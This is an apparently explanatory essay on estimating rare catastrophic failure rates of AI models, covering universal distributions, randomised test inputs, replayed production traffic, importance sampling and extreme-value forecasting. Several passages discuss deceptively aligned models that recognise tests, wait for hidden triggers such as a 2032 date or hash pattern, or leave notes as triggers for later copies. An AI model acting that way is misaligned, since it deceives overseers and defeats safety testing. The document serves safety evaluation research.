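If the noise replaces every token, the result is the uniform distribution over strings of that length. For 100-token strings, this distribution includes every failing input, each with probability about $10^{-470}$.

Almost all of these strings are nonsense. Even if 20 different tokens could come next at each point in a sensible text, only about $10^{130}$ strings of 100 tokens would be sensible, a fraction of $10^{-340}$. A model that failed on every sensible request and on no other string would therefore have a uniform failure rate of $10^{-340}$. If a model instead failed only on one garbled string in a million, its rate would be far higher, about $10^{-6}$. Unless the estimator can resolve probabilities near $10^{-340}$, the uniform failure rate mostly measures how the model handles nonsense.

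Real inputs have structure, and Levin's *universal distribution* gives more probability to structured strings of every kind. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) defines it as the distribution of outputs from a universal computer (one that can simulate any other) when its program is a sequence of random coin flips. The probability of a string $x$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $x$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If a 100-bit program can print one word a hundred times, that string has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. A random string has no short program, so its probability stays near $10^{-470}$.

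The attraction for safety testing is a theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Write $\mathbf{m}$ for the universal distribution. For every computable distribution $P$, and every input $x$,

$$2^{c_P}\,\mathbf{m}(x) > P(x), \qquad c_P = K(P) + O(1),$$

where $K(P)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $P$. This is a density-ratio bound with $\kappa = 2^{c_P}$. It holds for a deployment distribution that nobody can write down, as long as some program could. One can read $\mathbf{m}$ as a mixture of every computable distribution at once, with the share of each one shrinking as its program gets longer.

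*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the universal distribution "provably as good" as the true one for Bayesian inference when the true one is computable. But the constant $\kappa$ is too large to give a useful bound on rare failures. If the shortest program for the deployment distribution had only 1,000 bits, $\kappa$ could be $10^{301}$. A language model that imitates real requests takes billions of bits, so $\kappa$ could be far larger. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no one could work out the ratio for a given input.

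In a related result from 1992, presented in the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, Li and Vitányi proved that solving a problem well on average under the universal distribution is as hard as solving it in the worst case. Suppose an algorithm fails on some inputs of length $n$. The phrase "the first input of length $n$ on which this algorithm fails" describes one of them, and for a fixed algorithm it takes only about as many bits as writing down $n$. Because that input has a short description, it has a fairly high probability. A low enough average failure rate therefore rules it out, and if there is no first failure at that length, there are no others.

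The argument carries over to an AI model with a catastrophe detector. If the model fails on any input of a given length, its failure rate under the universal distribution is at least about $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, the detector and the length. So an average-case guarantee can, in principle, be a worst-case guarantee. In the theorem, the algorithm stays fixed while the inputs grow, so its length is only a constant. But for a model with a trillion eight-bit weights, written out in full, that constant is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and the estimator would have to resolve probabilities of about $10^{-2{,}400{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Some models have much shorter descriptions. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview of its work notes that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned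 without a training set. A language model's description would have to include its training data, or a way of generating it.

Complexity theorists responded by setting the universal distribution aside. Because it turns average-case questions into worst-case ones, the survey restricts itself to distributions that a computer can calculate or sample efficiently. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes what this restriction gives up. Antunes and Fortnow showed, under an assumption about replacing randomness with deterministic computation, that if a problem is easy on average under every efficiently samplable distribution, then the time needed for a particular input $x$ is at most

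$$2^{O(K^{\text{poly}}(x) - K(x) + \log |x|)}.$$

Here $K^{\text{poly}}(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ quickly. The hard inputs are those that a short program can print, but only after running for a very long time. A safety test built from efficient generators also misses inputs of this kind, including cryptographic triggers.

### Randomising what nobody can predict

Hilton's example of the model that waits for 2032 requires a more specific kind of variety in the test inputs. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he supposes that the model infers the current year from everything it reads, including the dates on newspaper articles. The developers could change the dates on old articles, but an intelligent model would probably notice the inconsistencies and conclude that it was being tested.

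An audience member asked how anyone could find a distribution that contains such triggers, and borrowed an example from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: people turned out to like ice cream, but few would have predicted that it had to be frozen. Hilton answered that developers can randomise whatever they cannot predict. For example, they don't know who will be president in 2032, so they draw the name at random. Nearly every document made this way will look wrong to the model, but if the developers randomise enough, the distribution should contain one that convinces it.

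The coverage is the product of the chances of getting each detail right. If the model checks three details, each with 1,000 equally likely values of which it accepts one, a convincing document turns up once in $10^9$ draws. With ten such details, it turns up once in $10^{30}$. Noise that wrote the same details token by token would also have to leave the rest of the document intact, whereas here only the blanks lower the coverage, however long the surrounding text is.

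The method depends on the developers leaving blanks for the details the model checks and including the true value among the options for each blank. If the model checks a detail they never thought to vary, such as the style of a web page or the version number of some software, every document in the distribution fails that check and the coverage is zero. Many real-world details are also related, such as a president, their cabinet and their policies. Drawing these details independently puts most of the probability on contradictory combinations, while drawing them jointly requires the developers to know how they are related.

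Another listener asked whether the probability mattered, or whether the aim was only to find that the model has a feature for 2032. Hilton sees the two as connected. A method that analyses the model's internals might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and show that the catastrophe follows if all three fire, without identifying what would make any of them fire. The randomised distribution makes it possible for all three to fire together, so such a method has a nonzero probability to estimate.

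### Red teams and generators as distributions

ARC's idea of treating a red team as a distribution over inputs works better when the red team is a program than when it consists of people. A program, such as a language model instructed to write dangerous requests, has explicit probabilities that an estimator can use. Nobody can write down the distribution for a team of people, and the only way to study it is to have them produce inputs.

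A language model gives much more probability to sensible text than the uniform distribution does. Suppose a request averages three bits per token under the model, so each token has a probability of about one in eight given the ones before it. A request of 100 tokens then has a probability of $2^{-300}$, or about $10^{-90}$. This is $10^{380}$ times its probability under the uniform distribution, but it is still tiny. If that exact request makes up a millionth of the assistant's requests, $\kappa$ is about $10^{84}$.

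The probability of one string understates a generator's coverage when many strings cause the same failure. If each of the 100 tokens has four interchangeable forms, there are about $10^{60}$ ways to phrase the request. If each phrasing has a probability of around $10^{-90}$, their combined probability is about $10^{-30}$. Generators therefore suit failures that depend on what a request means, but do badly on those that depend on its exact wording.

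Instructions widen the generator further. Developers can write a thousand different instructions for it, each defining its own distribution that supplies a thousandth of the test inputs. The result is a mixture of generators that share the language model's knowledge of text and differ only in a short instruction, which makes it a practical relative of the universal distribution. The mixture cannot produce inputs beyond the generator's knowledge or ability. Xu's post gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that expects to meet a particular input in deployment. If the red team does not know about that input, or cannot construct it, it cannot tell whether the model will fail.

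### Setting a condition that inputs must meet

Developers can sometimes describe a dangerous input without being able to make one. They can then define the distribution by taking a base distribution and keeping only the inputs that meet a condition. If a fraction $a$ of the base distribution meets the condition, each input that does becomes $1/a$ times as likely.

Hilton's example uses a cryptographic hash function, which quickly turns any text into a string of bits. As far as anyone knows, it is practically impossible to control the result by choosing the text. A model could act differently only on inputs whose hash begins with a long run of zeros. Only about one text in $10^{30}$ has a hash that begins with 100 zero bits, so restricting the test to such texts makes each of them about $10^{30}$ times as likely. Finding even one by drawing texts at random would take about $10^{30}$ attempts,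 or about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts per second.

Sampling is useless here, so the construction makes sense only for an estimator that works without samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says that the family of distributions must be flexible enough to include some that are computationally intractable to sample from. Whether any estimator can handle such a distribution for a real model is an open question. The developers also have to know which condition the model uses, and in principle it could use any of countless conditions.

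Easier conditions can be used to filter generated scenarios. A developer worried about models that recognise tests could generate many scenarios and keep only those that a classifier labels as real use. Williams and colleagues ran such a classifier on about 10,000 conversations from evaluations for scheming (covertly pursuing harmful aims). It labelled 99.99% of them as tests, so at that rate a developer would need about 10,000 attempts for each scenario kept. Even a scenario that passes may contain signs of a test that the classifier missed and the model under test notices.

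### Breadth against realism

If a model is deceptively aligned, test scenarios widen coverage only when the model believes they are real. If scheming scenarios make up a tenth of the test and the model recognises them as reliably as that classifier did, only about one in 10,000 of them would show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Their effective share of the test would then be $10^{-5}$. According to Williams and colleagues, the classifier seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Those cues are easy to remove, but a more capable model may recognise tests from subtler ones.

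The most realistic tests are built from production traffic, such as OpenAI's replays of past conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. A classifier labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. A second monitor found reasoning about the oversight process in 0.08% of replayed conversations, 0.12% of real ones and 62% of those from the scheming evaluations.

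OpenAI's public announcement, *Deployment Simulation*, describes pre-registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4. The full paper adds that the team froze the predictions before looking at the real rates, but that the predictions reflect a change to the method made after the model's release. Over all 20 kinds, the forecasts did no better on the study's main score than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecasts were closer to the real rates than that assumption for 8.

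The study also measured how much a shift in users' requests matters. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Replaying public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave errors of 2.4-fold on average, against 1.75-fold for recent private data. This is good news for outside auditors, who have no access to private logs, but it is little evidence about $\kappa$. A behaviour's overall rate averages over many inputs, so the requests that trigger it most strongly may be far more common in deployment than in old logs without changing the average much. The behaviours studied were also common enough to show up in a sample of a few hundred thousand conversations.

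Replayed traffic is flawed as a wide distribution because it gives no probability to requests that nobody has sent. The ChatGPT experiments also left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A real engineering assistant would get much of its work from these sources. To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. They add that even this would miss dangers from abilities that the old conversations never required.

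Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because much of their input comes from tools. OpenAI tested simulated tool replies on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own staff. A second model, GPT-5.4, invented the replies, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A judge then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. With the basic simulator, the simulated version passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, about chance level. This suggests that simulated and real sessions are close on average, but they could still differ greatly in rare cases.

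Because mixing distributions raises $\kappa$ so little, developers can combine tests from both ends of the scale. Half of the assistant's test could be replayed traffic, which keeps $\kappa$ near 2 for requests like past ones, and the other half could be split among noise, randomised details and instructed generators. The second half is more difficult. Its coverage figures are so small that counting failures cannot establish failure rates that low, and its most probable inputs are often the ones a model can most easily recognise as artificial.

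### Whether a generator settles the matter

One of the worst problems in this area is the lack of any mathematical description of real inputs. A generative model seems to offer a way around it. *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with pictures of animals. One network turns random noise into a picture, and a second network classifies the picture. Together they form a single function of the noise, which has a simple, exactly known distribution. If the catastrophe detector is also a neural network, "how often does this model cause a catastrophe?" becomes a fully formal question, with no reference to the outside world.

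In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that making the distribution formal helps much. ARC hopes to estimate failure rates from explanations of how a network works, but some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of world history. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. The generator must learn from real data, so it also contains many of them, and an explanation of the whole system would have to account for the generator too. He therefore thinks that making the distribution formal only moves the problem to the generator.

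A commenter replied that the extra work might be manageable. If explaining a network takes only a little more work than training it, developers could explain the generator too, since they had to train it anyway. Matolcsi accepted that this would solve the problem of extra work, but not the problem of empirical regularities. One ARC researcher, writing under the same post, came to agree with much of his view, including that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities. The one exception he and his colleagues had thought of was a failure rate for a formal distribution and a formally defined catastrophe. They did not find it especially compelling, partly because restricting the method to formal distributions limits its value.

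Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and answered the post by distinguishing more sharply between facts about computation and facts about data. ARC no longer accepts unexplained facts about computation. For instance, it aims to predict mechanistically how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent. ARC allows unexplained facts only about data from an unknown distribution, and it prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that favours simple facts would not accept it as an unexplained fact about the data. Christiano admits that distinguishing learning about data from testing a computation still needs substantial work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he includes making this distinction for models trained on real data in ARC's most ambitious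 goals, which he gives about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the researchers' own labour obsolete.

In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, which presents his own view of the research, Winer argues that developers may learn about the source of the inputs by sampling, as long as they analyse the model itself mechanistically. They have to sample because no analysis of a model's weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Winer considers this safe because nothing has optimised "the parameters of nature" to look good to developers, whereas training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to do so, and possibly to fool them.

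His simplest example is an input that follows a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. Developers use a sample to estimate the centre and then calculate the model's average output over the fitted curve. This method can accurately estimate the rates of very rare failures. Suppose the model fails when the input is more than seven standard deviations above the true centre, which has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. With a sample of 10,000 inputs, developers can estimate the centre to within about a hundredth of a standard deviation, and that error changes the estimated failure rate by only 7%.

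The result relies on the bell curve being right. If one input in a million comes from some other source, centred ten standard deviations higher, nearly all of those inputs cause a failure and the true rate is about $10^{-6}$, a million times the estimate. The sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing one of them. Winer says that a method like this probably needs some prior assumption about the shape of the input distribution, and that ARC has spent very little time on the problem. For a rare failure, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape, even when no adversary is choosing the inputs.

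Less of the input now comes from nature, too. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading data, but the problem is broader. An engineering assistant reads code, web pages and messages that other models have written. In a long task it also reads its own earlier output, and in OpenAI's tool experiment a language model wrote the tool results. Training shaped these models' parameters just as it shaped the assistant's. A model that behaves well in every sample might write something different when it matters, and a deceptively aligned assistant could leave a note that a later copy of itself would recognise as a trigger.

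When one of the developer's own models writes the input text, the developer could treat that model as part of the system and analyse both networks together. When Hilton's audience raised threats that unfold over many steps, he agreed that the method would have to cover repeated sampling and calls to outside programs, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious". When another company's model writes the text, the developer has no weights to analyse, so sampling is the only option, and Winer's reason for trusting it no longer applies.

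## Estimating the failure rate by sampling

Once developers have built an evaluation distribution $Q$, they need to estimate the failure rate on it, $Q(F)$. For the engineering assistant this rate may have to be as low as $10^{-13}$, far too small to measure by counting failures. Developers need far fewer draws if they sample mostly where they expect failures and then correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

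### Importance sampling step by step

This technique is importance sampling. The developers choose another distribution, the *proposal distribution* $R$, under which failures are more common than under $Q$. Write $f(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a failing input and $f(x) = 0$ if it isn't. Then

$$Q(F) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x R(x) \cdot \frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}\, f(x).$$

The last expression is the average of $f(x)\,Q(x)/R(x)$ over inputs drawn from $R$. To estimate it, the developers draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $R$, run the model on each, and check the outputs with the catastrophe detector. A failure counts as its *importance weight*, $Q(x)/R(x)$, which is small if the proposal made that input much more likely. They add up the weights of the failures and divide by $n$:

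$$\hat{Q}(F) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\, f(x_i).$$

Suppose that one request in a million under $Q$ involves toxic chemicals, and that the assistant fails on one in a thousand of those. The failure rate is $10^{-9}$. The developers use a proposal that takes half its draws from the toxic-chemical requests and half from everything else, and leaves the relative frequencies within each half unchanged. With 100,000 draws, they can expect these results:

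| Kind of request | Probability under $Q$ | Share of draws | Weight | Failures | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | $10^{-6}$ | 50% | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 50 | $10^{-9}$ |
| Everything else | about 1 | 50% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is correct, and with 50 failures its standard error is about 14%. Sampling directly from $Q$ would take 50 billion draws to get 50 failures.

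The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in the same proportions as $Q$ does. Every weight would then equal $Q(F)$, so a single draw would give the failure rate. Building this proposal would require already knowing every failing input and their total probability, but a good proposal approximates it by making failures common and keeping the relative probabilities of different kinds of failure close to those under $Q$.

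### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose the assistant also fails on every request whose attached drawings mix two systems of units in a particular way. Such requests have probability $10^{-8}$ under $Q$, so the true failure rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$. The developers don't know about these requests and use the same proposal. Their 100,000 draws have a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one.

In the other 1,999 cases, they again see about 50 failures and report a rate of $10^{-9}$, which is 11 times too low, with a standard error of 14%. In the one unlucky case, a failure with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate up to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, about 1,800 times too high. The average over many repetitions is exactly right, so statisticians call the estimator unbiased. But the developers run it once, and an unbiased estimator can be too low almost every time. The estimator's true standard error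 is about 41 times the failure rate.

If the sample misses a kind of failure, nothing in the sample shows it. A common check is the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few failures carry most of the weight. Here all 50 failures have the same weight, so the check gives a perfect score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which uses this measure to guide its own method, warns that an unobserved kind of failure can make the true error arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. The paper also gives an example of bad estimates that look good on relative mean squared error. For an event with a probability of about $10^{-10}$, the estimates were the most scattered of all and mostly too low, yet they showed the largest improvement over plain sampling on that measure. An estimate that is too low contributes at most 1 to the measure, even if it is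 zero, while one that is 100 times too high contributes 9,801.

Mixing in some draws from the original distribution limits the damage by capping the weights and giving every failing input some probability under the proposal. If the proposal could never produce some of the failing inputs, the estimate would be too low however many draws the developers took. In the example, half the draws are already ordinary requests, so no weight exceeds 2. But 50,000 ordinary draws without a failure only show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate among ordinary requests is below $6 \times 10^{-5}$. To catch rarer failures, the proposal has to target them.

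Importance sampling shares the main weakness of adversarial training. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding a failing input, and that developers can turn any red-teaming method into an importance sampler if they can calculate the weights. The estimate then misses the same kinds of failure that the red team misses.

### Four estimators on small language models

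Wu and Hilton tested whether such methods work on language models, in a setting simple enough to check. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and with the randomness turned off it outputs the token with the highest logit. For each test, they picked one target token and estimated the probability that a random input would make the model output it.

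The inputs came from eight distributions, each with a fixed length of 21 to 34 tokens and every token drawn independently. They included strings of hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python ending in a colon or starting with "if", a shouted line in capital letters, and jumbles of English or Spanish words. For each model and distribution, the researchers ran $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities, then normally picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could run the model only about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times, so plain sampling would usually miss the target.

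Both importance samplers start from the original distribution and favour inputs that push the model towards the target:

$$R(x) \propto Q(x)\, e^{s(x)/T}.$$

Here $s(x)$ scores the input, and a lower $T$ concentrates the draws on the highest scores. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much placing each token in each position would raise the target's logit, and updates these scores as it samples. It draws tokens independently, so it can't favour particular combinations, such as inputs whose last two tokens match.

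*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target's logit. It can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to $R(x)$ in the long run.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary draws, so they don't need to find a failing input. *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD), a simple baseline, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each draw, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap would shrink to zero.

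*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) works with the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes just before the logits. It splits each activation into a part $a$, along one direction chosen for its importance to the target, and the remainder $b$. It rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated across the sample, then assumes they are independent, which lets it pair the $a$ from any draw with the $b$ from any other. Pairing 65,536 draws this way gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the estimate is the fraction that would make the model output the target. A sorting trick avoids checking every pair.

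The gain from pairing depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. In an idealised example where both parts follow a bell curve, an event of probability $10^{-9}$ takes roughly 32,000 draws if the parts contribute equally, and 100,000 if one contributes twice as much as the other. If only one part contributes, the method needs a billion draws, the same as plain sampling.

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $\hat{p}$:

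$$\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1.$$

An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
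|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The comparison uses the best constant guess in place of plain sampling. Importance sampling beat extrapolation at every size, and GLD barely beat the constant. The gains are modest. MHIS scored 1.48 on four layers, the same as a method whose estimates were all about four times too low or all about eleven times too high. The constant guess's score is equivalent to estimates that are all about five times too low or all about 36 times too high.

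On average, ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS did better than ITGIS on prompts that pair letters with words (0.55 against 2.30) but worse on Spanish. Extra samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than the importance samplers, which suggests that its main problem is the independence assumption.

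The Alignment Research Center remains more interested in extrapolation than in importance sampling, because importance sampling does not give a useful estimate when the failing inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

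The setting is also far from the engineering assistant's. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but a catastrophic action would take many tokens and often many steps. Real requests don't consist of independent tokens, although developers could adapt the methods to inputs drawn from a generative model.

### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Fitting the curve that removed the zeros requires true probabilities, which nobody has in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions with a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no fitted curve. Both importance samplers often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest events.

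The paper also introduced an estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a tiny probability into a chain of moderate ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the target's logit is to being the largest. It discards the lowest scorers, records the share that survived, copies the survivors, and moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the current cutoff. It repeats this until the target's logit is the largest, and the product of the survival shares is the estimate. If half the population survives each of thirty rounds, the estimate is about $10^{-9}$.

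The method needs a model of which activations are typical in order to move the copies. The researchers fitted a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, because using a bell curve raised the loss about fivefold in their tuning runs. On a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike, multilevel splitting beat all three other methods (QLD, ITGIS and MHIS) on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. On a loss that penalizes underestimates more, QLD did best because its overestimates avoided the heaviest penalties.

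For a safety guarantee, overestimating the failure rate is better than underestimating it, because an overestimate can only cause a false alarm. But the developers would need to know that the method always overestimates, and its bias comes from a false assumption about one set of small models. Both QLD and multilevel splitting can also count activations that no text produces. The reference figures are noisy too. At a true probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion draws contain only about four successes, which gives a standard error of about 48%. The estimators' own errors are much larger, with a spread from token to token that ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

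### Rare inputs and rare outputs

With the randomness turned off, a behaviour can only be rare because the inputs that cause it are rare. Once the random bits vary, an output can also be rare for a given prompt. If $c$ is a prompt and $p(c)$ is the chance that the model fails on it, the failure rate is the average

$$Q(F) = \sum_c Q(c)\, p(c).$$

A failure rate of $10^{-9}$ could mean that the model always fails on one prompt in a billion, or that it fails on every prompt one time in a billion. In the first case, the failure rate can rise by a factor of millions if the bad prompt becomes popular, whereas in the second, changing the mix of prompts has no effect. Most models probably lie somewhere in between, so developers need to estimate how the failure probability $p(c)$ varies across prompts as well as its average.

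In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

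To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they used importance sampling over the outputs. Their proposal is a copy of the model with its internal activations shifted to make harmful answers more likely. They bring it back towards the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities and by letting the original model finish the answer. They weight each answer by the probability of the whole answer under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests picks the settings for all the requests.

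The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. The reduction was largest when the behaviour was rare, including in tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on harmless prompts. However, the reference figures came from only 10,000 draws, and the comparison left out requests that never produced a harmful answer in those draws, so it provides little evidence about accuracy far below $10^{-4}$.

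In the same study, another model reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the safety training. Rewording alone often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The lower estimate is far too small for the reference draws to check, but plain sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings do produce harmful answers after fewer samples. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide even to close paraphrases of it.

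### Training the proposal

Iterative unalignment reaches rarer events by training the proposal distribution. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* starts with a copy of the model and repeatedly adjusts the copy's weights to raise a *surrogate*, a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original's and grows stronger when the importance weights become uneven. After training, the researchers draw fresh outputs from the copy and reweight them. Training requires no examples of the event. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the surrogate could be higher whenever the agent tries to delete data, since the event can't happen without such an attempt.

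The researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate precisely. Most were of the form "this token appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens". The model assigns a probability to every token at every step, so each ordinary sample provides some evidence even about tokens it doesn't contain. The resulting reference probabilities had errors of around 1% for events as rare as $10^{-9}$. The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

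For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 draws to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even including training, it used less than 1/800 as much computation as plain sampling. Another method, which moves from one output to another by small changes, never produced an event rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

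The savings shrank as events became more complex. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the largest savings were 196-fold in draws and 11-fold in computation. For one fairly common event of this type, with a probability of about 1 in 150, training the proposal made the estimate take about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

The surrogates in these tests were also unusually informative. To estimate how often a token appears, the researchers rewarded the copy for making that token more likely. Developers of the engineering assistant might know only some of the forms a catastrophic plan could take, or none. If the surrogate leaves out one form, training can make that form less likely under the proposal, and the penalty can't reverse that. The estimate would then be too low for the same reason as in the units example.

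Developers who have a less safety-trained version of a model can also estimate how often rare outputs occur without using importance weights. They blend the two models' logits in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the fully safety-trained model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches that model, at least once the rate is below 50%. On the open model Qwen 3 4B, this method matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts (complete answers) and beat importance sampling. The test measured how well each method separated requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from requests that never do, which is easier than estimating the rate itself.

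The straight line was observed in these models, and nothing guarantees that it continues. The estimate also depends on the two versions failing in similar ways. If 90% of the safety-trained model's failures took a form that the other version never produces, the line would reflect only the remaining 10%, and the estimate would be ten times too low.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

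Jones and colleagues estimate how likely the worst query in a large set is to produce a given behaviour. They first measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour ($p(c)$ in the notation above), in a small test set. They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, to the highest of these values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

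The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. If the scores have a tail like that of the Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard shapes for extreme values, then $\ln S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, for high scores. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of $n$ queries should be roughly the one that a fraction $1/n$ of queries exceed. Setting $S(\psi) = 1/n$ and converting back to probabilities gives

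$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\, n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, $k$ is positive and the highest probability rises with $n$. For example, suppose that the test puts the worst query in 100 at $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 at $10^{-4}$. The logarithm shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
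|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 45% | forecast |

A test in which no query had more than a 0.01% chance of causing harm can therefore lead to a forecast that the worst of a billion queries will cause harm nearly half the time. The forecast is sensitive to the few values it is based on. In this example, about one query in 2.4 billion should cause harm more than half the time. If the worst query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast would be one in 2.5 trillion.

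Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The difference was larger for forecasts of how often queries exceed a set threshold, which were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method.

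To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or keyword, so they missed other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. It correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than 50% of answers. The researchers also varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, answers to such questions may not reflect how a model acts.

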